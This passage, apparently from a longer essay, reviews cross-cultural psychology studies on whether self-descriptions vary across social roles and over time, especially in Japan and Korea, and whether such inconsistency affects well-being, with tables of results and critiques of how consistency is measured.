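Church, Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Concept Consistency and Short-Term Stability in Eight Cultures*, gave students 30 traits, such as "talkative", "kind" and "lazy". The students rated how well each one described them with close friends, parents, professors, younger relatives and strangers, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Suppose that Hana, when she was a student, had rated only two of these traits:

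| Trait | Friends | Parents | Professors | Younger relatives | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kind | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The standard deviation of Hana's five "talkative" ratings measures how far they typically lie from their average. The average is 3, and the ratings differ from it by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of ratings, gives 1.5, and the square root of that is 1.22. The same steps for "kind" give 0.45. Hana's score is the average of the two, 0.84. Someone who gave each trait the same rating in every role would score 0.

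Researchers also use the average correlation between roles, as Sheldon and colleagues did, or the variance index, as Donahue and colleagues did. The variance index is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that one common profile explains.

The formula used to measure consistency affects comparisons between countries. A student who marks 3 or 4 for every trait in every role will have small standard deviations, so she will look consistent. But the correlations between her roles may be low, because her ratings differ so little from trait to trait that a few one-point changes can alter their pattern. Japanese students choose middle answers more often than North Americans do, so correlations and the variance index may exaggerate their inconsistency, while the standard deviation may understate it. A difference that appears on both kinds of measure is more credible than one that appears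 on only one.

### Japan and Korea against the rest of Asia

Eunkook Suh's *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being* (2002) used the variance index and found that a single profile explained, on average, 52.8% of the variance in Koreans' ratings and 64.0% in Americans'. *Culture, Cross-Role Consistency, and Adjustment* (Church, Anderson-Harumi and colleagues, 2008) found a similar gap between Japan (53.1%) and the United States (65.7%). In *"Who Am I?"* (2001), Kanagawa, Cross and Markus had Japanese and American participants complete sentences about themselves in different settings instead of using rating scales. The kinds of things the Japanese mentioned changed more from one setting to another.

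These results fit Markus and Kitayama's theory that people in collectivist cultures see themselves through their relationships and so have less reason to be the same in all of them. But the 2008 comparison also covered Australia, Mexico, Malaysia and the Philippines. The average correlation between roles was .52 in Japan and .65 in the United States, compared with .67 in Malaysia and .68 in the Philippines, both of which psychologists usually class as collectivist. If collectivism made people vary across roles, students in those two countries should have been less consistent than American students.

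The 2012 study added China and Venezuela. In the table, a higher correlation means more consistency across roles, and a higher standard deviation means less. The last column shows how much the average rating changed when the students described themselves again a month later. The Venezuelan students described themselves only once.

| Sample | Students | Correlation between roles | Standard deviation across roles | Change in a month |
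|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 102 | .71 | .70 | – |
| China | 223 | .69 | .65 | .54 |
| Malaysia | 268 | .69 | .63 | .66 |
| United States | 153 | .68 | .69 | .55 |
| Mexico | 158 | .65 | .71 | .64 |
| Australia | 122 | .63 | .69 | .47 |
| Philippines | 167 | .61 | .70 | .64 |
| Japan | 191 | .43 | .81 | .63 |

Japan is the only clear exception, and it differs on both measures. Its gap from the United States looks much wider on the correlations than on the standard deviations, where it is about 0.6 of the typical difference between two students in the same country. This is what one would expect if Japanese students do vary more but their preference for the middle of the scale inflates the gap on the correlations. When the students answered again a month later, the Japanese still had the highest standard deviation, .74, but it was no longer reliably higher than the Mexicans' .67 or the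 Filipinos' .69.

The Chinese students were as consistent as the Americans. The Malaysian sample, in which 123 of the 268 members were of Chinese descent and 131 were Malay, supports this indirectly. If Chinese heritage made people much more changeable, it should have lowered the Malaysian average, but that average was as high as China's.

Locke, Church and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Situational Self-Consistency in Nine Cultures*, counted seven earlier studies that compared Western countries with China or Southeast Asia. Two found less consistency in China or Southeast Asia, one found more in China, and four found no difference. All three studies that included Japan or Korea found less consistency there than elsewhere. So the evidence supports the view that people in Japan and Korea are less consistent than people in most other places, but not a general difference between East and West.

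Church and colleagues tested three explanations of Japan's low score. One was self-construal, which Suh had used to explain the low Korean scores. Another was cultural tightness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how firmly people punish those who break them. Neither accounted for any of the gap. The Japanese saw their country as the tightest of the eight, but the Malaysians and Chinese rated theirs nearly as tight and were much more consistent. On the self-construal questionnaires, the Japanese scored low on independence but also on seeing themselves through groups and relationships, which weakens the case that interdependence explains their variability.

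The remaining explanation was dialecticism. Japanese students scored higher than American students on a shortened Dialectical Self Scale, and in the two countries combined, students with higher scores varied more across roles. When Church and colleagues controlled for these scores, the link between nationality and variability fell from .30 to .13 and was no longer statistically significant. Dialecticism also accounted for Japan's gap with Australia, Mexico and Venezuela, and for part of its gap with Malaysia and the Philippines.

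This supports the dialectical account less strongly than it may seem, because the scale includes items about behaving differently in different company and so partly measures the variability it is meant to explain. Church and colleagues therefore tested the scale's three parts separately. The items on contradiction alone accounted for some of the gap in four of six comparisons, but their typical effect was about half that of the items on changing behaviour.

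The Chinese results are a bigger problem for the idea that accepting contradiction and change makes people inconsistent across roles. Chinese students were almost as dialectical as Japanese students (4.22 against 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference too small to be reliable), so their consistency should have been closer to that of the Japanese than to that of the Americans.

### Stable patterns of change

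A person can be quiet at home and loud with friends, and stay that way for years. English and Chen (2007), in *Culture and Self-Concept Stability*, suggested that East Asians often know themselves in this conditional way, such as "if I am with my parents, then I am quiet." They found that Asian Americans were less consistent than European Americans across relationships, but not across places. Within each relationship, Asian Americans were about as stable over time as European Americans.

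People who expect everything to keep changing might vary as much between two places as between two relationships, whereas people who adapt to others would vary mainly depending on who they are with. English and Chen attributed their results to dialecticism, chiefly the part that concerns changing one's behaviour, but the results look more like adaptation.

Their participants all lived in the United States. Church and colleagues tested the same idea across countries by looking at how each student's traits varied from role to role. They first subtracted the national average for each role, so that a pattern most Japanese students shared, such as being formal with professors, wouldn't count as consistency in an individual student. Then they correlated what was left with the same student's pattern a month later. The average correlation was .55 in both Japan and the United States. It was highest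 in Australia (.63) and lowest in Malaysia (.38).

One Japanese woman, for example, reported being less conscientious than average with her parents and more conscientious than average with her professors, and she gave nearly the same pattern a month later. A Japanese man reported the opposite, and his pattern was about as stable as most people's. This variation was therefore part of their personalities, and anyone who knew the man well could have predicted that he would be careful at home and less careful in class.

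The variation also followed much the same patterns across countries. In all eight, students saw themselves as more outgoing in roles where they felt close to people and enjoyed themselves. They also saw themselves as a little less organized and disciplined where they felt close to people, perhaps because they could relax. Extraversion changed far more with company than the other traits did, so much of the inconsistency psychologists record is people being more outgoing with those they like. Emotional stability changed least.

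### Separating norms from dispositions

Locke and colleagues point out that social expectations often make people consistent, although many theorists assume the opposite because parents want one thing and friends another. Nearly everyone wants other people to be considerate, and hardly anyone wants them to be bossy or irresponsible. Someone who does what others want will therefore be considerate and responsible everywhere, and will look consistent even without being personally inclined to be either.

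To separate the two sources, Locke and colleagues surveyed 1,882 university students aged 30 or under in the United States, Canada, Australia, Ecuador, Mexico, Venezuela, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines. The students rated how often they showed each of 20 traits in four situations: at home with parents, at home with siblings or similar relatives, at college with friends, and at college with professors. They then rated how often the other people in each situation would consider it desirable or appropriate for the student to show that trait. These expectations are the students' beliefs about what others want, which may differ from what the students want of themselves.

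Locke and colleagues could then measure four things in each country: how well students' traits in one situation predicted their traits in another, how similar the expectations were from one situation to the next, how closely students matched the expectations in a given situation, and how consistent students were after adjusting for those expectations. The table shows the results for four of the countries. Each number is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-point difference in the predictor. For example, the .44 for the United States means that an American who showed one trait a point more than another in one situation tended to show the first 0.44 of a point more than the second in the other situations.

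| Measure | United States | Japan | Malaysia | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across situations | .44 | .29 | .49 | .59 |
| Similarity of expectations across situations | .60 | .63 | .62 | .70 |
| Match between expectations and reported traits | .56 | .34 | .57 | .55 |
| Consistency after allowing for expectations | .20 | .19 | .23 | .35 |

Japanese students were again the least consistent, even though the expectations they reported from other people were as similar across situations as those American students reported. This counts against the suggestion that Japanese students are less consistent because Confucian rules prescribe different conduct for different relationships.

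Japanese students were much less likely than students elsewhere to say they were the way they thought other people wanted them to be, whereas the theory of interdependence would predict that they were more responsive to expectations. This difference fully accounted for their low consistency. When Locke and colleagues controlled for it, Japanese students were as consistent as those in the English-speaking countries and Malaysia.

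Locke and colleagues repeated the analysis on what was distinctive about each student. Nearly everybody says that they are more often considerate than lazy, so the researchers subtracted the national average for each trait in each situation. The remaining score showed how far a student differed from her compatriots, which is closer to what her friends would mean by her personality. After the researchers also allowed for expectations, the consistency figure was .28 in both the United States and Japan, so Japanese students' distinctive traits carried over from home to college as much as American students' did.

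### What this does to the dialectical explanation

Locke and colleagues reasoned that if dialecticism lowers consistency, it should do so by weakening the influence of personal dispositions. People who see their character as fluid have less reason to express the same traits everywhere, but just as much reason to meet other people's expectations. Japan and the United States should therefore differ in the consistency that remains after controlling for expectations, but they did not. Locke and colleagues concluded that their data supported trait theory, which predicts that people everywhere have stable dispositions, better than the cultural theories.

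The conclusion is fair for Japan, but a defender of the dialectical account could reply that a dialectical student might be especially willing to admit that she is often considerate and often bossy, although she knows that nobody wants her to be bossy. She would then match expectations less closely than a student who thought that one trait ruled out the other. Locke and colleagues assumed that a weak match couldn't be a sign of dialectical thinking, but in her case it would be.

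Modesty would produce the same pattern. If Japanese students are reluctant to call themselves as considerate as others would like, their reported traits will fall short of expectations whatever they are really like. Locke and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing a study of East Asians who had lived in Britain for less than five years. They were less likely than British natives to claim desirable traits consistently, but more likely to admit undesirable ones consistently. If they were simply more changeable, they would not have admitted their faults more consistently.

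This could also explain why dialecticism seemed to account for Japan's gap in 2012. When Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues controlled for self-criticism, the gap between East Asians and Euro-Americans on their questionnaire about contradictory traits disappeared. If self-critical people also tend to score higher on the Dialectical Self Scale, the scale may have accounted for Japan's low consistency partly because it also measured students' modesty. A direct test would measure modesty, dialecticism and expectations in the same people, preferably in Korea and China as well, which Locke and colleagues did not include.

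The ratings are also self-reports. There is some reason to trust them. Locke and colleagues cite a study by Ching and colleagues (2013) in which students in China, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico and the United States rated their traits in particular situations and then recorded their social experiences for two weeks. The ratings predicted the experiences about equally well in all five countries. It is harder to know how well students represent other people. Locke and colleagues' Japanese participants attended a university in Osaka, and those in the 2012 study attended one in nearby Nishinomiya, so the two studies agree about Japan, but both sampled students from the same region.

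Latin Americans were the most consistent group, even after adjusting for expectations. Locke and colleagues mention *simpatía*, a norm of social warmth that may lead people to behave with friends as they learned to at home. But they had not predicted the result, and three similar studies, all by Church's group, had not found it. If the result holds up, it is another problem for the idea that close families and strong group ties make people behave differently depending on whom they are with.

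### Change over months and years

The students in the 2012 study described themselves again a month later. The Japanese students' ratings changed by an average of 0.63 of a point, about as much as those of the Mexicans, Filipinos and Malaysians, so the Japanese did not stand out as they had across roles. Australians' ratings changed least (0.47), followed by those of the Chinese (0.54) and Americans (0.55). Japan still had the lowest correlations between the two dates, though these have the same weakness as correlations between roles.

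A month is too short to learn much about Hana, who thought she was timid at twenty but no longer did at thirty-five. *Culture Is Associated With the Experience of Long-Term Self-Concept Changes* (Haas and vanDellen, 2020) compared Japanese and American adults who had described themselves on two occasions years apart. The Japanese had changed more, by 1.66 standard deviations, which would mean that the typical Japanese participant had changed more than about 95% of the Americans. But Haas and vanDellen had rescaled the scores because the interval between the two occasions differed between the countries. Without the rescaling, the difference is a negligible 0.11 standard deviations.

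Rescaling of this kind is reasonable if people change at a steady pace. If one woman's ratings move by half a point in four years and another's move by half a point in nine, the first has changed more than twice as fast. But self-ratings don't change steadily, because people seldom give exactly the same answers twice, and this variation is as large after a month as after a decade. The ratings of Church and colleagues' American students moved by 0.55 points in one month. At that pace they would move by 6.6 points in a year, on a scale whose ends are only 4 points apart.

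The unscaled figure errs in the opposite direction because it doesn't account for the Japanese having had less time to change. The real difference is probably between the two, and much closer to 0.11 than to 1.66. Until researchers use equal intervals in both countries, there is little reason to think that Japanese adults' views of themselves are much less stable over the years than Americans'.

### Where people describe themselves as consistent

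Another approach is to ask people directly whether they are the same whoever they are with, as Vignoles and colleagues (2016) did in 33 nations. Consistency was one of the seven dimensions in their survey. The ways of being independent that a community emphasized depended on its economic development and religious heritage as well as its individualism.

Uskul and colleagues (2023), in *Neither Eastern nor Western*, compared people in Spain, Italy, Greece, Cyprus, Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt with people in Japan and Korea and in Britain and the United States. The Mediterranean participants described themselves as more consistent than either of the other groups. They also described themselves as more different from others and more self-reliant, but also as more connected and committed to those close to them. Uskul and colleagues had expected an unusual mixture because these societies prize honour,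 which requires people to defend both their own worth and their reputation. People with a reputation to protect have good reason to behave consistently in front of anyone who might talk about them.

These are answers to direct questions, so the reference-group problem applies to them as it does to the Dialectical Self Scale. The role ratings are less affected, because the researcher, not the participant, works out how much the answers vary. But the Mediterranean results are consistent with those from the Dialectical Self Scale, on which Turkish and Italian students firmly rejected contradiction. Markus and Kitayama had grouped many southern European cultures with Japan as interdependent and expected people there to be flexible. If the ideal of being the same person in all company is typical of any one region, that region is more likely to be the eastern and southern Mediterranean than the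 United States.

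## Whether well-being depends less on consistency in East Asia

Japanese students vary more from role to role than students in most countries do. Cultural psychologists predict that this variation harms their well-being less than it would harm that of Americans. To test the prediction, researchers measure consistency and well-being in the same people and compare how strongly the two are correlated in different countries.

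### Consistency and approval in Korea and the United States

Eunkook Suh studied this question in his 1999 dissertation with 123 Korean and 84 American college students. He measured how consistently they saw themselves across roles and how high their subjective well-being was. In psychology, subjective well-being usually means being satisfied with one's life and having more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. He also collected reports from a friend and a relative of each student.

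Suh reported in a 2002 article that well-being depended less on consistency among his Korean participants than among his American ones. Other people judged consistent participants favourably in the United States but not in Korea.

The second result may explain the first, if consistency benefits people only where other people reward it. But happiness could also lead to approval, since people tend to think well of cheerful friends.

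Suh found a similar but weaker contrast between men and women in the United States. So whatever makes consistency matter more to some people than others also varies within a country.

The apparent benefits of consistency may come from other qualities. In a separate study for the 2002 article, Suh found that people with more consistent views of themselves also knew themselves more clearly, were more assertive, and were less affected by how others saw them. An American employer, for example, may like an applicant because she is assertive, without noticing whether she behaves the same way at home.

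The samples were also small for comparing correlations between countries. If consistency had correlated .50 with well-being among the 84 Americans, the correlation among the 123 Koreans would have had to be about .26 or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. A study this size can therefore detect only a large difference between countries, and it may exaggerate the difference it detects.

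### Feeling bad and finding life meaningful

Church's group examined this question in six countries in a 2008 study. In all six, students who were less consistent across roles were less well adjusted in some respects. The link was most reliable in the United States and weakest in Japan.

They also measured personality coherence, or how far people's different sides make sense to them as a whole. Coherence predicted adjustment in all six countries, but no better in the collectivist ones. One might have expected it to matter more there, because Kitayama and Markus thought people could be coherent without being consistent. Coherence may well help people, but it seems to help Australians as much as Malaysians.

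Psychologists distinguish hedonic well-being, which is feeling good and being satisfied, from eudaimonic well-being, which is living a life that one finds meaningful and in which one grows. A new parent, for example, may have little hedonic well-being but plenty of eudaimonic well-being. In *Relating Self-Concept Consistency to Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Eight Cultures*, Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2014) measured both kinds among students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan. The students rated their traits in various roles on two dates a short time apart, so the researchers could study stability over time as well as consistency across roles.

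In every country, students who were more consistent and more stable had fewer unpleasant feelings and were less neurotic. Consistency and stability were more reliably associated with eudaimonic well-being in the individualist countries than in the collectivist ones, although the Chinese results only partly fit this pattern.

This solution doesn't fit the earlier findings neatly, because they did not divide in the same way. The difference Suh found between Koreans and Americans was in subjective well-being, which is hedonic. But Dunkel and colleagues found in 2010 that consistency went with fewer unpleasant feelings in both Singapore and the United States, with no reliable difference between the two countries. The hedonic findings therefore include one clear difference, for Korea, and the weak link reported for Japan in 2008. When Church's group collected new data on negative feelings, the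 Japanese link was no longer weak.

The eudaimonic result also has two possible interpretations. Students in collectivist countries may find meaning in things that have little to do with having a uniform character, such as being useful to their families. Or the questionnaires may have been designed for people who see themselves as independent. Many such questionnaires ask about personal growth, purpose and confidence in one's own opinions. An American who thinks of herself as a distinct individual with a settled character will easily agree with such statements. In that case, part of the link between consistency and eudaimonic well-being would exist because both measures capture the same outlook.

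### Ratings at the end of the scale

Some of the link between variability and unhappiness may come from how variability is measured. Baird, Le and Lucas argued in 2006 that the usual measure also reflects how favourably people rate themselves. People whose ratings are near the end of the scale have little room to vary. Suppose students rate "kind" from 1 to 5 in each of five roles. A student whose ratings average 4.8 must have given four 5s and a 4, for a standard deviation of 0.45. A student whose ratings average 3 may have given a 3 in every role, for a standard deviation of 0, or 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, for a standard deviation of 2.

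Happy people tend to rate themselves near the ends of the scale, high for good qualities and low for bad ones, so they will look consistent even if consistency does not contribute to their well-being. Researchers can check for this by comparing people whose average ratings are the same. Baird and colleagues concluded that the link between variability and poor well-being was probably an artefact of this kind.

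The same arithmetic could make the link look weaker in Japan even if varying between roles did as much harm there as in the United States. Japanese students tend to rate themselves closer to the middle of the scale, so its ends would limit their variability less, and that variability would be less closely tied to how favourably they see themselves.

In 2014, Church and colleagues explained the link psychologically, concluding that variability across roles and instability over time have a universal basis in temperament. A student who is easily upset may describe herself differently with her parents than with her friends because her mood differs between them. She will also tend to rate herself low on good qualities because she is often unhappy with herself. If so, comparing only people with the same average ratings removes part of the real effect along with the artefact.

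This preserves the link between consistency and well-being but gives little support to the idea that consistency is good for people. If a nervous temperament causes both the variability and the bad moods, teaching Hana to behave the same way with everyone would leave her just as nervous.

### Being consistently what others want

In their survey of nine countries, Locke and colleagues also measured self-esteem and mood. Students reported their mood by rating how much they had experienced each of ten feelings, such as joy, loneliness and guilt, in the past month. The table gives Locke and colleagues' estimates of how much more consistent students were across home and college for each standard deviation of higher self-esteem or better mood, using four versions of consistency. As in the comparison of countries, "distinctive" traits are measured against the national average, and the expectations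 are what students thought other people wanted of them.

| Kind of consistency | With self-esteem | With better mood |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | .083 | .077 |
| All traits, allowing for expectations | .027 | .018 |
| Distinctive traits | .033 | .031 |
| Distinctive traits, allowing for expectations | .022 | .012 |

The first figure is fairly large. The average American student scored .44 on consistency, so by this estimate an American one standard deviation above average in self-esteem would score about .52, and one standard deviation below average, about .36. That gap is roughly as large as the difference in consistency between the United States and Japan.

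In the second row, the link between consistency and well-being falls by about two-thirds for self-esteem and three-quarters for mood. The happier students were largely those who believed that they behaved as other people wanted. Since parents, friends and professors want much the same qualities, these students also scored as consistent.

Locke had found something similar in 2006, as did Gage and colleagues in their study of East Asians in Britain. Well-being was higher among people who consistently denied having bad qualities and lower among those who consistently admitted to them. This evidence suggests that someone who is consistently lazy and bossy would be happier if he sometimes behaved better.

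A small link between self-esteem and this kind of consistency remained after every adjustment. Locke and colleagues take this as some support for the view that consistency is good for people even when others don't particularly want the traits they show. But people one standard deviation higher in self-esteem scored only .022 higher on this consistency, which averaged .28 among the Americans.

Nationality made little difference to these results. Among the eight other countries, only Malaysia differed reliably from the United States. Consistency and self-esteem were more closely linked in Malaysia, but the difference disappeared after the adjustment for expectations. Locke and colleagues point out that this contradicts the 2013 meta-analysis's suggestion that consistency matters more for psychological adjustment in individualist countries.

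Locke and colleagues' test for differences between countries was strict, however. The Malaysian difference was .070, with a standard error of .026. If the estimate for Japan was about as uncertain, the test would have detected a difference between the Japanese and American links only if it was nearly .07. That is most of the size of the link, so the test could have missed a link half as strong in Japan. They also measured only hedonic well-being, for which Church's group had found no difference either.

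### Changing over the years

Haas and vanDellen studied the stability of self-descriptions over several years in 630 adults from the Tokyo area and 3,731 Americans. The Tokyo group averaged about 54 years old and the Americans about 47, so we can learn more about ordinary adult life from them than from students. Participants described themselves with 30 adjectives on two dates, about four years apart in Japan and nine in the United States. On both dates they also answered questions about their feelings, satisfaction with life, psychological well-being (a eudaimonic measure) and closeness to their families. Haas and vanDellen adjusted for each person's well-being on the first date, so their results concern changes in well-being since then.

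Americans whose self-descriptions had changed more, in whatever direction, had lower well-being on every measure. In Japan, change was generally not associated with lower well-being. This difference between the countries was largest for eudaimonic well-being, in line with Church's results over a much shorter period.

Haas and vanDellen also found that Americans who came to describe themselves less favourably were worse off, especially if they had become less assertive or less conscientious. Those who came to describe themselves more favourably gained little. Haas and vanDellen suggest that the harm of changing at all cancels the benefit of changing for the better, because American culture discourages change. A simpler explanation is that losing a good quality hurts more than gaining one helps.

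The next table shows how much well-being rose with each standard amount of favourable change. The figures describe people near the average, since the American line flattens as the change becomes more favourable. Haas and vanDellen multiplied every American change by four-ninths, which makes each unit of change look more than twice as important. The last column shows the American figures multiplied by four-ninths, which approximately undoes this effect if Haas and vanDellen put both countries on one scale after the rescaling.

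| Measure of well-being | Japan | United States, as published | United States, without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings | .04 | .33 | .15 |
| Absence of unpleasant feelings | .06 | .30 | .13 |
| Satisfaction with life | .10 | .24 | .11 |
| Psychological well-being | .08 | .40 | .18 |
| Closeness to family | .06 | .12 | .05 |

Without the rescaling, the American figures are still at least twice the Japanese ones for feelings and psychological well-being, but about equal to them for satisfaction with life and closeness to family. As with the amount of change, the best estimate probably lies between the two versions, nearer the one without rescaling. The finding about change in any direction is more secure, because in Japan that link was about nil for most measures and would stay about nil in any units.

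Haas and vanDellen warn that the adjectives did not work in quite the same way in the two countries, which limits any comparison. It is also unclear whether the change in self-view or the change in well-being came first. Someone whose marriage fails or who loses her job may become unhappy and, as a result, describe herself as less confident than she did nine years earlier. Adjusting for her earlier well-being doesn't rule this out, because both changes happened between the two measurements.

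### Varying between relationships and within one

A person can be inconsistent between relationships, such as by being quiet with her parents and loud with her friends, or within one relationship over time, such as by being warm with her mother one week and cold the next. English and Chen found in 2011 that European Americans who varied more between relationships felt less authentic and had poorer relationships, but this was not true of Asian Americans. In both groups, people who varied more within a relationship over time felt less authentic and had poorer relationships.

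This is roughly what one would expect if people often vary between relationships because they are adapting to each one. Hana's parents know her as quiet and her friends know her as loud, so both know what to expect. If she were sometimes quiet and sometimes loud with her parents, they would not know what to expect, which would be frustrating in Osaka as well as in Chicago. The finding also suggests that Asian Americans are not generally protected from the harms of inconsistency. But the participants all lived in the United States, and authenticity and good relationships are only part of well-being.

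In a study of Chinese and American participants, Boucher (2011) drew a related distinction between varying from role to role and describing oneself in contradictory ways within one role. Hana would be doing the second if she called herself both obedient and defiant with her parents. Contradiction within a role is closer to the contradictory self-description that psychologists use to measure dialectical selves, whereas most of the studies of well-being measure only variation across roles. Boucher's Chinese participants were less consistent across roles than the Americans, and Haas and vanDellen cite the study as evidence that culture affects how much people tolerate such variation.

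According to *Dialecticism and the future self in cultural contexts* (2018), people of mixed race often change how they identify themselves, depending on whom they are with or their stage of life. A man with one Asian and one White parent, for example, may feel more Asian among Asian relatives. Such changes predicted lower well-being only among people who had less dialectical views of themselves. This is the most direct evidence for the cultural psychologists' idea, because it links the lower well-being to people's own outlook rather than to their country.

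*Striving for Unity in a Culturally Fragmented World* reports two studies of people who identify with their state or province, their nation and the world as a whole. Those who kept these identities separate tended to be less clear about who they were and, as a result, to have lower well-being. Those who integrated them had higher well-being. As with personality coherence, the benefit seems to come from fitting different sides together, which does not require giving any up.

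### Worse lives or more mixed answers

Psychologists have asked whether contradiction harms dialectical people less, and also whether dialectical people are worse off on average. Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues (2004) concluded that they are worse off, as measured by the usual questionnaires. Mainland Chinese and Asian American participants described themselves more ambivalently than Westerners, both on a self-esteem questionnaire and in their own words. Differences in Dialectical Self Scale scores helped account for the Asian groups' lower self-esteem and well-being.

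In the last of their four studies, an experiment, Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues primed dialectical thinking, bringing it to participants' minds before measuring their psychological adjustment. More dialectical thinking went with lower reported adjustment. Because the researchers caused the change in thinking, this is better evidence about the direction of influence than a correlation from a survey.

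However, a brief prompt cannot have changed anybody's marriage or career. It may have lowered people's mood, or it may only have made them think of both sides when they answered. The way questionnaires are scored makes the second explanation plausible. The standard self-esteem questionnaire has five favourable statements and five unfavourable ones, and researchers reverse the scores on the unfavourable ones before adding up. On a scale from 1 to 5, a woman who marks 4 for every favourable statement and 2 for every unfavourable one scores 40 out of 50. Another woman, who thinks well of herself but also thinks she is sometimes useless, marks 4 for everything and scores 30, although she agrees with the favourable statements just as strongly.

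Whether she is worse off depends on how much the thought of being useless troubles her, which the score doesn't measure. If she is as content as the other woman, her answers are just more complete.

Some findings suggest that mixed answers do not fully explain the link between dialecticism and lower well-being scores. Hisanaga notes in *The relationship between dialectical self and hedonic, eudaimonic, and social well-being* that the 2004 research linked dialecticism to lower life satisfaction as well as lower self-esteem. The most common life satisfaction questionnaire contains only favourable statements, so agreeing with opposites cannot lower a person's score, though answering moderately can. Dialecticism also correlated with neuroticism among Zell and colleagues' students, and being moody and easily upset is unpleasant in any culture.

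Church's group found a similar pattern across eight countries. *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being* (2013) reports that students in the Asian samples scored lower on most aspects of eudaimonic well-being, and that dialecticism accounted for part of the difference. The study also tested self-determination theory's claim that everybody needs autonomy, competence and good relationships. Students' sense that these needs were met predicted their well-being to a similar degree in every country. If the Asian students had simply been giving vague answers, this link should have been weaker in their samples.

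The 2014 results on unpleasant feelings also make it hard to attribute the whole cultural difference to moderate answers. Moderate answers narrow the range of scores, which should have weakened the link between consistency and unpleasant feelings in Japan, but Church's group found the link there as elsewhere. However, people may answer questions about recent feelings more straightforwardly than questions about whether their lives have meaning.

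To tell whether dialectical people score low on well-being because they are less happy or because they give mixed answers, researchers would need evidence that does not depend on agreement scales. They could ask friends and relatives, as Suh did, or have participants record their moods during the day. If dialectical people seemed no unhappier than others to their families and recorded no more bad moods, their low scores would probably reflect how they answer the scales.

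Dialectical people could be somewhat less happy on average and yet suffer less from each additional inconsistency. The 2004 experiment concerns average well-being, while the study of changing racial identities concerns how well-being changes with inconsistency, so neither refutes the other.

### Clarity about oneself

Some recent research has moved from consistency to self-concept clarity. *Relationship between college students’ self-concept clarity and subjective well-being* reports that students with a clearer view of themselves had higher well-being, partly because they felt more in control of their lives and found more meaning in them. The analysis assumes that clarity comes first, but meaning in life might just as well make people clearer about themselves.

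The cultural objection may also apply to measures of clarity. Hana could know exactly what she is like, quiet at home and loud with her friends, but she would still lose points on the standard questionnaire, which gives credit for seeing oneself as the same in different situations. According to *Self-concept clarity*, a review of the field, the questionnaire therefore arguably contains an independent, Western ideal of the self. The review reports that Japanese participants scored lower on clarity than Canadian ones, and that their self-esteem depended on it less.

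The review nevertheless rejects the conclusion that consistency does not matter outside the West, based on the eight-country study of 2014. It describes the cultural differences in that study as ones of degree, not direction, and proposes that some coherence in what people know about themselves supports well-being broadly, while cultures differ in which form of coherence they value. This fits the findings on personality coherence and integrated identities. However, the review is slightly more confident than the evidence allows, because Church's group described the link between consistency and eudaimonic well-being as less reliable in collectivist countries, and in some of them there may have been hardly any link.

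### What a weaker correlation shows

The evidence for a weaker link between consistency and well-being in East Asia is strongest for eudaimonic well-being and for comparisons of the United States with Japan or Korea. It is poor for feelings, and also for East Asia as a whole because the Chinese results are mixed. Even where the link is weaker, several factors unrelated to whether inconsistency does harm could explain it.

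A weaker correlation between consistency and well-being in East Asia might reflect a narrow spread of consistency scores. In a village where every adult smokes twenty cigarettes a day, smoking will not correlate with lung disease, because no one smokes less than anyone else. Similarly, if nearly everyone in Osaka varied a great deal between home and work, the differences among them might be too small to show how varying affects them. Comparing people within Osaka cannot settle what would happen if everyone there varied less.

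The precision of the questionnaires also matters, because a noisy measure weakens every correlation it is used in. Suppose the true correlation between consistency and well-being is .40 in two countries. If both questionnaires have reliabilities of .80 in one country, researchers will observe a correlation of about .32. If the reliabilities are .60 and .70 in the other, they will observe about .26. Translation and unfamiliar wording could easily produce a difference of this kind, which is one reason Locke and colleagues checked that their well-being scales worked similarly in all nine countries.

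The link is weak, but in the 2008 study less consistent students in Japan were still less well adjusted in some respects, as they were everywhere else. A correlation also averages over people for whom inconsistency matters a great deal and people for whom it hardly matters. The research on changing racial identities suggests that both kinds of people can live in the same town. Hana may be either kind, and we can't tell which from her nationality or her country's average.

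Consistency and well-being are more strongly correlated in the United States, but this does not show that inconsistency is harmful there. The correlations may reflect temperament, other people's approval or the shape of the rating scale, and making an American more consistent would not necessarily change any of these.

Researchers in this area often go further and infer what people value from what correlates with their well-being. Haas and vanDellen, for example, hold that linking changes in the self-concept to well-being can show how a culture values or tolerates such changes. But people value many things that do little for their happiness. A man may keep telling the truth because he values it, even when this harms his career and friendships. In a survey of people like him, honesty might have no correlation with well-being, or a negative one, but it would be a mistake to infer that they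 don't value it. The reverse mistake is also possible, since height may correlate with happiness among people who have never wished to be taller.

Suh's finding about approval comes closer to measuring values, because it concerns how people judge others, but it shows only what other people approve of. A Korean student whose friends don't think better of her for being consistent may still want to be, perhaps for religious reasons or because she is tired of adjusting. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants both how consistent they are and how consistent they would like to be, then compare the gap between the two answers in Seoul and in Chicago.

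## Whether accepting contradictory traits means accepting a divided will

Even if researchers asked people in Seoul and Chicago how consistent they would like to be, the answers would probably be about how they come across to others, not about whether they mind being torn between two things they want. The cultural findings count against Frankfurt only if people who accept opposite descriptions of themselves are also at ease siding with opposite wishes. Research on mixed feelings, on how people live with their choices, and on whether they see their goals as their own is more relevant to the will than trait ratings are.

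### Feeling good and feeling bad

Schimmack, Oishi and Diener (2002) studied how often people in 38 countries felt pleasant and unpleasant emotions. They expected the two frequencies to be negatively correlated, but more weakly in Asia, where a dialectical outlook treats happiness and sadness as compatible. The negative correlation was weaker in Asian countries than in Western ones. It was also weaker than in collectivist countries outside Asia, so collectivism does not explain the difference.

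Church's group found a starker contrast in their 2008 study of six countries. The correlation between positive and negative feelings was −.29 in the United States and .32 in Japan. Students who felt good more often than others tended to feel bad less often in the United States but more often in Japan.

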